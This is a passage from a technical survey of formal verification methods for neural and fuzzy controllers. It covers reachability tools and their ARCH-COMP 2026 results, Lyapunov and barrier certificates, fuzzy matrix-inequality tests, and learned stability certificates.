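Branch and bound could still help with tables of a few million rules. A rule whose words do not fit any input in the current part of the range has strength 0, so the verifier can drop it, much as it fixes a stable ReLU. With eight inputs, only 256 rules remain once the part lies inside a single cell. The verifier would not have to check all 1.7 million cells one by one, because bounds on a larger region can prove the requirement for many cells at once. But each rule's strength would be a product of eight degrees, and the relaxation errors from the multiplications would add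 up.

No one seems to have published an attempt to run this kind of verifier on a fuzzy controller, and none of the competition's 30 benchmarks contains one. The engine-wear model in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* would be a good model to try this on, because bounds on its early layers could rule out many combinations of cases in later layers.

Such results already exist for the fuzzy tree's neural counterparts. One of the 2026 benchmarks consists of three convolutional networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor data. The requirements include monotonicity and limits on the prediction for given input ranges, which resemble the properties proposed for the fuzzy tree. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, finding 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The monotonicity requirements apply only near selected data points, whereas the fuzzy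 tree is meant to be monotonic over its whole range.

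## Following the network and the plant over time

Reachability analysis shows where the car or the pendulum can end up, which bounds on a single pass of the network do not. It computes every state that the controller and plant together can reach from a given set of starting states. For the cruise controller, the starting set might contain all gaps from 40 to 45 metres and all closing speeds from 4 to 5 metres per second. The analysis bounds the network's command over this set, then uses the plant's equations to find where the cars can be until the next measurement. The set of possible states at that measurement becomes the new starting set, and the cycle repeats up to a chosen time limit, called the horizon.

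Each computed set is an over-approximation, so the loop is safe up to the horizon if no set contains an unsafe state, such as a gap of zero. An overlap is inconclusive because the loop may never reach the unsafe states in the set. The sets must also cover the time between measurements, or the analysis could miss a collision that happens then. Controllers usually hold their command constant during that time, so Shen and Chou add the command to the plant's state as a variable that does not change until the next measurement.

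### Why the sets grow

A loop with one state shows the main difficulty. Let the next state be x + u, where the command is u = −0.5x, and let x start anywhere between −1 and 1. Each step halves x, so after k steps the state lies within 0.5ᵏ of zero, or about 0.03 after five steps.

Now suppose the analysis passes only the range of u from the controller to the plant. With x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, it must allow x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, although the controller never produces that pair. The half-width of the computed set grows to 1.5 after one step and to 1.5ᵏ after k steps, or 7.6 after five, even though the loop itself converges.

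Li and colleagues avoid this by giving alpha-beta-CROWN the controller and plant as one function, so that x + u becomes 0.5x. The verifier returns a box of possible next states, and they repeat the computation from that box. However, a box can't represent how the state variables depend on each other. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates the set of possible states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around a rotated square has sides √2 times as long as the square's. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect.

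One could instead bound all the steps together as a single long function. Shen and Chou compared this with their step-by-step method over ten steps of a neural plant model. The joint bounds were slightly tighter but took about 100 times as long to compute.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Describing the state and the command by formulas that share unknowns is a better way to keep the links between them. In the one-state loop, the state is x = s, where s is an unknown between −1 and 1. The command is then −0.5s, and the next state is exactly 0.5s.

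A zonotope extends this to several states. It is a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. A linear step changes the directions but not the unknowns, so rotating a square by 45 degrees loses no precision. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of unknowns, so the set can have curved edges.

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial, usually in the starting state, and an interval called the remainder that bounds the polynomial's error. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) give the rules for calculating with Taylor models in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*. To add two Taylor models, one adds the polynomials and the remainders. To multiply them, one multiplies the polynomials, and the new remainder must cover each polynomial times the other's remainder, plus the product of the two remainders. For example, if s lies between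 -1 and 1 and both factors are s with an error of up to 0.1, the product is s² with an error of up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21.

For a plant that changes continuously, the tool finds a polynomial approximation to the solution and then proves a bound on its error. For example, for ẋ = −x over 0.1 seconds, starting from any x₀ between −1 and 1, the approximation at time τ can be x₀(1 − τ). The tool assumes that the true solution stays within r of this approximation. Integrating the equation under that assumption gives a new error bound of 0.005 + 0.1r. For r = 0.01, the new bound is 0.006, which is smaller than r, which proves that the assumed bound holds. If the new bound is larger than r, the tool tries a larger r or a shorter time step.

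The remainders cause trouble when the loop repeats. Suppose the network's command is only approximately −0.5x, with an error of up to 0.05. The size of the set after five steps then depends on how the tool records the errors:

| What the tool records | Half-width after five steps |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and u | 8.3 |
| Formulas in s, with all errors in one interval | 0.69 |
| Formulas in s, with a new unknown for each error | 0.13 |

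In the middle row, the part that depends on s shrinks to 0.03. But the interval is not linked to the command, so it grows by half at every step and also gains a new error of 0.05. Zonotopes avoid this by giving each error its own direction. The number of directions keeps rising, so a tool has to merge some from time to time.

Le and colleagues use another remedy, called shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part until it covers the remainder too. For example, 0.5s with an error of 0.05 becomes 0.55 times a new unknown. In the one-state loop, this also gives 0.13 after five steps. With several states, the polynomial part and the interval usually have different shapes, so the enlarged set contains some extra states.

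### From Verisig to CROWN with Taylor models

Verisig, an earlier tool from the same research group, treated the network as if it were part of the plant. It used the fact that a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), solves a simple differential equation. Let g(t) = σ(tz). Then g starts at ½ when t = 0, reaches σ(z) when t = 1, and obeys

dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g).

The right-hand side of this differential equation is a polynomial, so a tool for hybrid systems can compute a layer of sigmoids by following the equation for one unit of artificial time and then return to the plant's dynamics. The method needs a smooth activation function, such as a sigmoid or tanh. Le and colleagues apply a similar idea to controllers that choose each command by gradient descent, treating each descent step as a transition of a digital system inside the physical one.

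Later tools bound the network's output directly and differ mainly in the sets they use. NNV uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but also place linear constraints on the unknowns. POLAR passes a Taylor model through the network, replacing each activation function with a polynomial and an error interval.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools that took part in the 2026 competition for neural control systems:

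- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and builds the result into its analysis of the plant.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- CROWN-Reach bounds the network with the linear bounds of CROWN, the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, and follows the plant with Taylor models. It can also split the starting set and analyse the parts in parallel.
- immrax uses CROWN's linear bounds too, but encloses the states in intervals or polytopes. It assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of holding each command until the next measurement.

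Shen and Chou's own tool, DiffReach, also joins CROWN to Taylor models, and runs both on a GPU. To combine them, it requires the upper and lower lines around each output to have the same slope. For example, if a ReLU's input z ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, its output lies between 0.8z and 0.8z + 0.08, so DiffReach can represent it as 0.8z plus an interval from 0 to 0.08. This is a linear Taylor model, which preserves the output's dependence on z when it is substituted into the plant's equations.

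They write that POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically pass only intervals between the network and the plant. However, CROWN-Reach's developers say in the competition report that they combine the linear bounds symbolically with the Taylor models. The developers' account seems the better evidence.

DiffReach's largest test used a group of six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the computed ranges of position were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. Simulated runs can miss extreme states, so the computed ranges may overestimate the true ones by less than this ratio suggests.

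### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network carries hidden values from one step to the next, so the same measurements can lead to different commands. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) note in *RampoNN* that an analysis can handle a controller with finite memory by adding the memory to the state, which increases the number of dimensions. This also applies to a fuzzy controller that adds up past errors.

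Another option is to unroll the recurrent network into a feedforward one with a copy for each time step, but the unrolled network quickly becomes large. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids unrolling by using hybrid zonotopes, which are sets described with some unknowns that can only be −1 or 1. These unknowns encode whether each ReLU is active, so the sets are exact. Each unstable ReLU at each time step adds one such unknown, four continuous unknowns and three equations.

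The user can cap the number of binary variables to limit computation. The method uses them for the ReLUs where a linear relaxation would add the most area, and relaxes the others.

Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs and dampers. They trained a recurrent network with 4 memory units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate an existing controller. By the fifth step, nine ReLUs were unstable, so computing the exact set took nine two-valued unknowns. Using only two gave a larger set that contained the exact one.

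They also ran the analysis backwards to find every starting state that leads to a chosen unsafe region at the fifth step, which gives an engineer more than a single counterexample. But the method makes no allowance for differences between the real carts and the network that imitates them, so results that are exact for the two networks may be wrong for the carts. The test was also very small, with 12 memory units in the loop and five steps.

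### What the tools proved in 2026

The ARCH-COMP category for neural control systems had 12 benchmarks in 2026, all with feedforward networks. All four tools ran on the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the event does not rank the tools. Some tools did not report results for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Plant states | Horizon (control steps) | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | all four |
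| Cart with rotating arm (TORA), staying in bounds | 4 | 20 s (20) | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| TORA, reaching a goal, two controllers | 4 | 5 s (10) | all four |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
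| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | all four |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | CORA, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | none |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also found violations for an airplane with 12 states and for a second controller for the double pendulum. The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, concerns aircraft that must avoid each other.

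The immrax proofs apply to a controller that updates its command continuously, and this assumption can change the result. The single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but with continuous updates, immrax found a run that returns to the permitted range too late. For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another.

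None of the networks has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons, so they are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP. They are still difficult to verify, partly because the analysis has to cover many control steps. The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and its requirement applies from 8 to 10 seconds, so the analysis must go through 400 control steps before that period begins. CORA proved this requirement only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

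JuliaReach could handle the quadrotor only when the starting range in each of six dimensions was 100 times narrower, which shrank the starting set to a trillionth of its volume. CROWN-Reach proved the full case by dividing the starting set into 1,024 parts, which took nearly an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds.

The docking spacecraft has simple linear dynamics, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear requirement, which limits the speed to 0.2 m/s plus a term proportional to the distance from the target. The starting set is also close to this limit. At its nearest corner, about 99 metres from the target, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so even a small over-approximation creates an apparent violation. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting velocities were halved, which leaves a much larger margin.

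Training can matter more than size in how hard a network is to verify. The two navigation networks have the same number of neurons, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust network in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the standard one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 25 parts for the robust network and 640 for the standard one.

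A simplified model can weaken a proof, as it does for VerticalCAS. This system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Many advisories allow three accelerations, so ten steps can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acceleration sequences. The tools instead modeled a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

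For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle acceleration but found a violation with the acceleration that looks worst at the time. The proof therefore does not establish the safety requirement. Even a proof with the worst-looking acceleration would be incomplete, because that choice may lead to a helpful advisory later.

The set of solved cases has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote part of its code. Its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40.

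### A fuzzy controller in the same loop

None of the benchmarks has a fuzzy controller, so a comparison has to rest on how the tools work. A controller like Arnett and colleagues' pendulum controller, with one polynomial per cell, suits them well as long as the set stays inside one cell. Take the earlier example cell, where the torque is

T = 0.75e + 0.6ė − 0.5eė.

Let the error be e = 0.2 + 0.1s₁ and the error rate ė = 0.25 + 0.1s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are unknowns between −1 and 1. Substituting gives

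T = 0.275 + 0.0625s₁ + 0.05s₂ − 0.005s₁s₂.

A Taylor model of degree two or a polynomial zonotope can represent this formula exactly. A linear representation must treat the last term as an error of up to 0.005. The output of a ReLU network can also be represented exactly when every ReLU is stable over the set, because the network is then linear there and even an ordinary zonotope is enough.

Both kinds of controller become harder to verify when the set crosses a border between pieces. The tool can split the set at the border, which keeps the result exact but multiplies the number of cases. Tsujio and colleagues point out that a control program with k branches has kᴴ possible paths over H steps. For the pendulum's 36 cells and ten steps, that is about 3.7·10¹⁵ paths.

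Most of these paths are impossible. A set narrower than the cells in both directions touches at most four of them at a time. With five inputs the maximum is 32, but the tool has the grid's borders in advance, whereas it must find a network's borders.

The other option is to bound the controller over several pieces at once. CROWN-Reach looks like the easiest tool to adapt for this, because its bounding library accepts custom operations as well as standard layers. An engineer could enter the whole fuzzy controller as one function, as is possible with alpha-beta-CROWN.

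CORA and JuliaReach are designed for controllers that are networks with layers, but their plant analysis already handles nonlinear equations, so an engineer could put each cell's polynomial into those equations and write code to select the cells. Both teams wrote custom code for VerticalCAS, which switches between nine networks in a similar way. Using immrax would mean assuming continuous feedback, which may not match the real controller. Hybrid zonotopes and star sets have flat faces, so they cannot represent the eė term exactly.

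A polynomial controller would not remove the errors that come from the plant. The sine in the pendulum's equation still needs an approximation, and the result still feeds into the next step. Shen and Chou measured how such errors grow for a neural quadrotor controller. At the basic horizon, the computed sets had about 1.9 times the volume of sampled ones. At five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6, even without counting the runs whose sets became infinitely large. Dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets from 42% to 24%.

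A successful proof may cover only a narrow range of starting conditions and a short time, as in the cruise-control benchmark. The gap between the cars starts at 79 to 100 metres, with the lead car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the following car at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². All four tools proved that the gap remains safe for 5 seconds, but the lead car is still travelling at about 23 m/s at that point. The proofs do not cover the rest of the braking, or a following car that starts at 31 m/s. A proof for a fuzzy controller analysed in the same way would have the same limits.

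## Proving stability and safety for unlimited time

The cruise-control proofs cover only 5 seconds. A proof for unlimited time has to cover every step at once. Lyapunov functions make this possible for stability, and barrier certificates for safety.

### One inequality for every step

Take the loop with one state again, written as x′ = 0.5x, where x′ is the next state, and let V(x) = x². Then

V(x′) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x²,

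which is negative for every x except 0. It makes no difference whether x is the first state of a run or the millionth. V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the state tends to 0. The computed ranges for this loop grew because errors carried over from one step to the next, but here there is nothing to carry over.

In general, V must be 0 at the equilibrium, the state in which the loop should settle, and positive everywhere else. It must also decrease at every other state:

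- In discrete time, V(g(x)) < V(x), where g(x) is the next state.
- In continuous time, ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where ẋ = f(x) and ∇V is the gradient of V. The left-hand side is the V̇ of the pendulum test.

In their tutorial, Li and colleagues impose the slightly stronger condition that V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ per step, which also guarantees a rate of convergence.

Few controllers can recover from every state, so a proof usually covers a region, such as all states with V(x) below a limit ρ. If V decreases throughout that region, a run that starts there can't leave. The proved region is part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the loop converges.

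A barrier certificate is a function h that is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, it must satisfy one of these conditions:

- In continuous time, ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0.
- In discrete time, h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for some γ above 0 and at most 1.

So h may fall, but the closer it gets to 0, the more slowly it must do so, and it never becomes negative.

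For the cruise controller, a natural candidate is h = d − v²/12, the gap minus the distance needed for full braking at 6 m/s². Suppose the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the controller reacts continuously. With braking a, h changes at the rate −v + va/6, so at h = 0 the condition holds only under full braking. The toy network fails the condition because it brakes at only 4.4 m/s² at a gap of 1.33 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s, and a car that starts there crashes. A car that starts further back may never get into that state, but proving this would require a different h.

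### Fuzzy systems and matrix inequalities

*Stability analysis and design of fuzzy control systems* (1992) is an early paper on fuzzy stability. Much of the research in this area uses the quadratic function V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. This method requires a Takagi-Sugeno model of the plant, in which each rule contains a linear system.

Mehran (2008), in *Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Modeling for Process Control*, derives such models from a plant's equations. One of his examples is

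ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂³,
ẋ₂ = −x₂ + (3 + x₂)x₁³.

With z₁ = x₁x₂² and z₂ = (3 + x₂)x₁², this becomes ẋ₁ = −x₁ + z₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = z₂x₁ − x₂, which would be linear if z₁ and z₂ were constant. For states between −1 and 1, z₁ lies between −1 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 4. Each of the four combinations of these extremes gives a rule with its own linear system. The membership functions weight the four systems according to where z₁ and z₂ lie between their extremes, and the weighted average reproduces the original equations exactly.

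The blend is exact only if the t-norm is the product. In a numerical example for another plant, Mehran combines the membership degrees with the minimum and gets 7.28 for a rate whose true value is about 7.62. He attributes the difference to rounding, but using the product with unrounded degrees gives the exact value.

If the rules have matrices Aᵢ and normalised strengths hᵢ, then ẋ = Σ hᵢAᵢx and

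V̇ = Σ hᵢ xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x.

V therefore decreases if every matrix AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ is negative definite, meaning that xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x < 0 for every x other than 0. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities, because the unknown entries of P are multiplied only by constants. Convex optimisation can find a suitable P or show that none exists, up to rounding error.

In Mehran's example, the simplest choice is V = x₁² + x₂², and the four conditions then require z₁ + z₂ to lie between −2 and 2 for each combination of extremes. The largest sum is 5, so the test fails. No other P would help, because the linear system with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 4 is itself unstable. If the states instead lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the largest sum is 0.125 + 0.875 = 1 and all four conditions hold, so every run that starts within 0.5 of the origin converges to it.

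A fuzzy controller adds conditions, because several of its rules can apply together with several of the plant's. Let plant rule i be ẋ = Aᵢx + Bᵢu and controller rule j be u = −Fⱼx, with the same membership functions for both. Writing Gᵢⱼ = Aᵢ − BᵢFⱼ, and ≻ 0 and ≺ 0 for positive and negative definite, the loop is stable if one matrix P satisfies

P ≻ 0,
GᵢᵢᵀP + PGᵢᵢ ≺ 0 for every i,
(Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼᵢ)ᵀP + P(Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼᵢ) ≺ 0 for every pair i < j.

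Apart from P ≻ 0, r rules give r + r(r − 1)/2 conditions. With 49 rules, as many as in the pendulum's table, there are 49 + 1,176 = 1,225 conditions. An engineer can drop the condition for each pair of rules that never apply together. On a seven-by-seven grid like the pendulum's, only 156 pairs share a cell, which leaves 49 + 156 = 205 conditions.

Fewer rules also mean fewer conditions. Mehran needs 16 rules to represent a pendulum on a cart exactly, which gives 136 conditions. Two rules, which give three conditions, are enough for an approximate model, but the proof then applies to the approximation and not to the original equations.

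Checking that each rule is stable by itself is not enough. Consider two discrete-time rules:

- x₁′ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ and x₂′ = x₁
- x₁′ = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ and x₂′ = x₁

Either rule alone brings every state to 0, but switching back and forth between them can make the state grow by a factor of 1.87 every two steps. This growth is impossible if V decreases under both rules with the same P.

### What the matrix test ignores

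The inequalities contain no membership functions, so they must hold for every mix of the rules, including mixes that never occur. Suppose one rule gives ẋ = −x and the other ẋ = 0.5x, and the second never has more than half the total weight. Then ẋ is at most −0.25x for positive x and at least −0.25x for negative x, so the loop is stable. The test still fails because it requires the second rule to be stable on its own.

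*Fuzzy Logic Control System Stability Analysis Based on Lyapunov's Direct Method* (Precup, Tomescu and Preitl, 2009) keeps part of this lost information. The plant has the form ẋ = f(x) + b(x)u and can be nonlinear, and V is still xᵀPx. The derivative of V is F(x) + B(x)u, where F and B follow from the plant and P. Where B is positive, V does not rise as long as u ≤ −F/B. If the output of every active rule meets this limit, the controller's output also meets it, because it is a weighted average of the rule outputs. Each rule therefore needs checking only where it is active, and adding a rule requires only one more check.

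Precup and colleagues designed a nine-rule controller for a pendulum on a cart this way. When the pendulum is momentarily still, their V allows only one force for each angle, the same kind of restriction that ruled out Arnett and colleagues' candidate. The controller meets this restriction because three of its rules use a formula that includes the sine of the angle.

Other researchers replace the single matrix P with a different matrix for each region, which gives a piecewise Lyapunov function. Each matrix then has to suit only the rules active in its region. The pieces must also fit together at the borders, because otherwise V could jump upwards when a run crosses one.

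A fuzzy Lyapunov function blends several quadratic functions with the controller's own membership functions:

V = Σ hᵢ(x) xᵀPᵢx.

In continuous time, V̇ then includes the rates at which the strengths hᵢ change, and the proof needs limits on those rates. In discrete time, it doesn't. If rule i gives the next state as Aᵢx, stability follows when every Pᵢ is positive definite and AᵢᵀPₖAᵢ − Pᵢ ≺ 0 for every i and k. For 49 rules that means 2,401 conditions, compared with 49 for a single P. The larger test can succeed where the smaller one fails, but it still covers mixes of rules that never occur.

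### Training a controller and its certificate together

A loop with a neural controller rarely comes as a blend of a few linear systems. Researchers therefore often make V a neural network too, and train it together with the controller. The usual method is counterexample-guided training:

1. Train both on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to decrease.
2. Search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition.
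3. Add them to the training data and train again.
4. Once the search finds no more, have a verifier check the whole region.

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced an early version of this method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), using an SMT solver both to find counterexamples and to prove the final result. Yang, Dai and colleagues write in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) that the method struggled beyond two dimensions. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues report the more serious problem that the trained controller does not output the command needed to hold the system at the origin, so the origin is not an equilibrium and the claimed convergence guarantee is unsound.

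Yang and colleagues found a programming error that affected DITL, a 2023 method by Wu, Clark and others, on an aircraft model with six state variables. Each variable ranged from −1 to 1, and the check was meant to leave out only states in which all six were within 0.1 of zero. The code instead left out every state in which *any* of them was, which amounts to 47% of the region (1 − 0.9⁶). After the code was corrected, training on this model no longer succeeded.

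Yang and colleagues build some of the requirements into the networks. They subtract the controller network's output at the equilibrium and add the command needed there, so the controller always gives the correct command at that point. They also construct V so that it is 0 at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere for any weights. During training they search for counterexamples by following gradients, which takes much less computation than calling a solver, and they run alpha-beta-CROWN only after training.

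Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then certified the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside it. The new condition requires only that every state in the box either has V ≥ ρ or is followed by a state that is inside the box and has a lower V. V no longer has to decrease outside the certified region, and the region can extend to the edge of the box. For x′ = 0.9x in two dimensions, with V = x₁² + x₂², the old method certifies a disc that fills 79% of a square box, and the new one certifies the whole square.

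Counterexamples are single points, but a verifier computes bounds over whole regions, and these bounds can remain loose even when no counterexample is left. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the bounds in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. They divide the box into parts, compute the verifier's bound on the violation in each, and adjust the weights to lower it. They split unproved parts further as training continues, and start the final verification from the resulting division.

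### Certified regions and verification times

The controllers these groups verified are small. Yang and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and a quadratic V, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In a harder version, the controller receives only six lidar distances and must estimate the quadrotor's state. The proof for that version covers four state variables and four estimation errors, within a box in which the height varies by at most 10 centimetres either way.

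| System | Dimensions | Time model | What the verifier proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Yang and colleagues) | 2 | discrete | convergence | 33 s |
| Planar quadrotor (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | discrete | convergence | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor (Shi and colleagues) | 6 | discrete | convergence, region 16 times larger | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar (Yang and colleagues) | 8 | discrete | convergence | 8.9 h |
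| Quadrotor with lidar (Shi and colleagues) | 8 | discrete | convergence, region 164 times larger | 0.8 h |
| Four small systems (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 2 | continuous | convergence to a small set | 3–4 s |
| Cart-pole (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 4 | continuous | convergence to a small set | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 6 | continuous | runs never leave a certain set | 58 h |
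| Full quadrotor (Li and colleagues, 2025) | 12 | continuous | nothing | – |

Volume ratios exaggerate progress in high dimensions. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times as wide in each. Speedups also vary. Shi and colleagues report factors of 80 and 11 for the two quadrotors, while Li and colleagues attribute a factor of five to training on bounds for a planar quadrotor.

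Continuous-time systems are harder to verify because the verifier must bound the gradient of V multiplied by the plant's equations, and linear bounds on products are loose. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues still beats the SMT solver dReal, which took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-dimensional systems and returned no result for the cart-pole.

Their method first trains V towards a function that approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. It samples states on both sides of the current estimate and enlarges the training box as simulated runs reach further out. Counterexample-guided training then removes the remaining violations. For the planar quadrotor, the resulting region is about 150,000 times larger than the best earlier one, although the baselines use discrete time, so the comparison is not exact. They searched the full region for counterexamples and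 found none, but did not prove the result. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million simulated runs converged, although longer searches often still found states where V rises.

Simulated runs that converge are weak evidence that a controller is stable. In an experiment with the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor that left out the second stage, every trained controller passed the test with simulated runs, but none passed the search for counterexamples.

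Two papers from 2026 extend this approach. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* includes the verification in the training loss by passing zonotopes through the network. When the loss reaches zero, the barrier certificate is valid and needs no separate check. *Training with Hard Constraints* applies a related idea to plants with random disturbances and up to five dimensions. In all of its case studies, ordinary pre-training left at least one sampled state that violated the conditions.

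Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use decentralised certificates for groups of robots and platoons of vehicles. These certificates take account of each member's neighbours and can be reused in another system with the same structure. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) addresses plants whose equations are unknown. It identifies the equations from recorded data, assuming that they combine known basic functions, and then trains and verifies a controller for the identified equations.

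### Comparing the two searches

| | Fuzzy model with one matrix P | Learned controller and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | entries of P, and the gains Fⱼ when designing a new controller | weights of the controller and of V |
| Search | convex optimisation, which finds a P if there is one | gradient training, which can miss certificates that exist |
| Check | a finite list of matrix inequalities | one condition at every state in a region |
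| Meaning of failure | no quadratic V works for every mix of the rules | this V rises somewhere, or the verifier ran out of time |

When the gains Fⱼ are also unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknowns. Substituting X = P⁻¹ and Mⱼ = FⱼX makes them linear again, so convex optimisation can find the controller and the certificate together. No similar substitution makes training a neural controller a convex problem.

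Neither kind of failure proves that the loop is unstable. Arnett and colleagues' linear pendulum controller, for example, failed its test but is stable. When a verifier returns a state where V rises, the engineer can start a simulation from that state, and training can use it to correct V. A failed matrix test doesn't directly identify a state to examine.

The neural and fuzzy methods overlap more than the table shows. For both quadrotors, Yang and colleagues' V is a quadratic function like the one in the fuzzy tests, with only 21 matrix entries in six dimensions. Their check differs in using the controller's actual output at each state. An engineer could check a fuzzy controller the same way, using its real membership functions, and would no longer have to allow for impossible mixes of rules. This requires searching the state space, which takes a lot of computation beyond a few dimensions,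 whereas the matrix test needs no such search.

### Why the equilibrium needs separate treatment

At the equilibrium, V and its change are both 0, so a proof that V decreases has no margin there. For example, take the loop x′ = 0.5x with V(x) = x². For states between −w and w, V(x′) lies between 0 and 0.25w², and V(x) lies between 0 and w². A verifier that bounds the two separately can't rule out a rise in V of up to 0.25w². Splitting the range doesn't help, because the part that contains 0 has the same problem however small it is.

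A learned V can also have real violations near the equilibrium. Suppose training puts the minimum at 0.01 instead of 0, so V = (x − 0.01)². Then V(x′) − V(x) = −0.75x² + 0.01x, which is positive for x between 0 and about 0.013, even though the loop converges. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues doesn't guarantee that V is 0 at the origin, so they expect such violations.

One remedy is to tolerate a tiny rise in V. An example in Li and colleagues' tutorial requires V(x′) − 0.9V(x) to be below 10⁻⁶. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or less, so the proof no longer establishes that the state reaches the equilibrium.

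Another option is to leave out a small set V ≤ c₁ and prove that V decreases wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger limit c₂. If runs also can't leave through the sides of the box, every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the small set in finite time and stays there. Leaving out a small box instead gives no such guarantee, because a run could enter the box and come out again at a higher V. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, the verifier proved the decrease only for V between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that runs with V ≤ 0.2 stay there, but not where they settle.

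For many engineering purposes, staying very close to the equilibrium is enough. To prove full convergence, an engineer can treat the small set around the equilibrium separately. If the loop is smooth at the equilibrium, it is almost linear nearby, with some matrix A. A matrix P with AᵀP + PA ≺ 0 then proves convergence, as long as the remaining nonlinear terms are small enough. This test works because xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x shrinks in proportion to the squared distance from the equilibrium and never changes sign. If a ReLU network has a fold at the equilibrium, each side of the fold has a different matrix, and the engineer again needs either one P that works for all of them or a piecewise function.

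## Deductive proofs that treat the network as a component

A learned barrier certificate is valid for one controller, so engineers who retrain the network have to check the certificate again, with network and plant in the same formula. Yet they often know which commands are safe before any network exists. For example, a car following another must always stay far enough back to avoid a collision by braking fully. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses such knowledge to divide the proof. A theorem prover analyses the plant and a network verifier checks the network, so neither tool has to analyse both together.

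### One formula for the loop

The theorem prover is KeYmaera X, which works in differential dynamic logic. This is the logic in which Platzer writes safety requirements as P → [α]Q. For a controller and its plant, the formula has the form

safe start → [(controller; plant)*] safe.

The semicolon means "followed by", and the star means "repeated any number of times". If the system starts in a safe state, every run of the controller and plant stays safe, however long it lasts.

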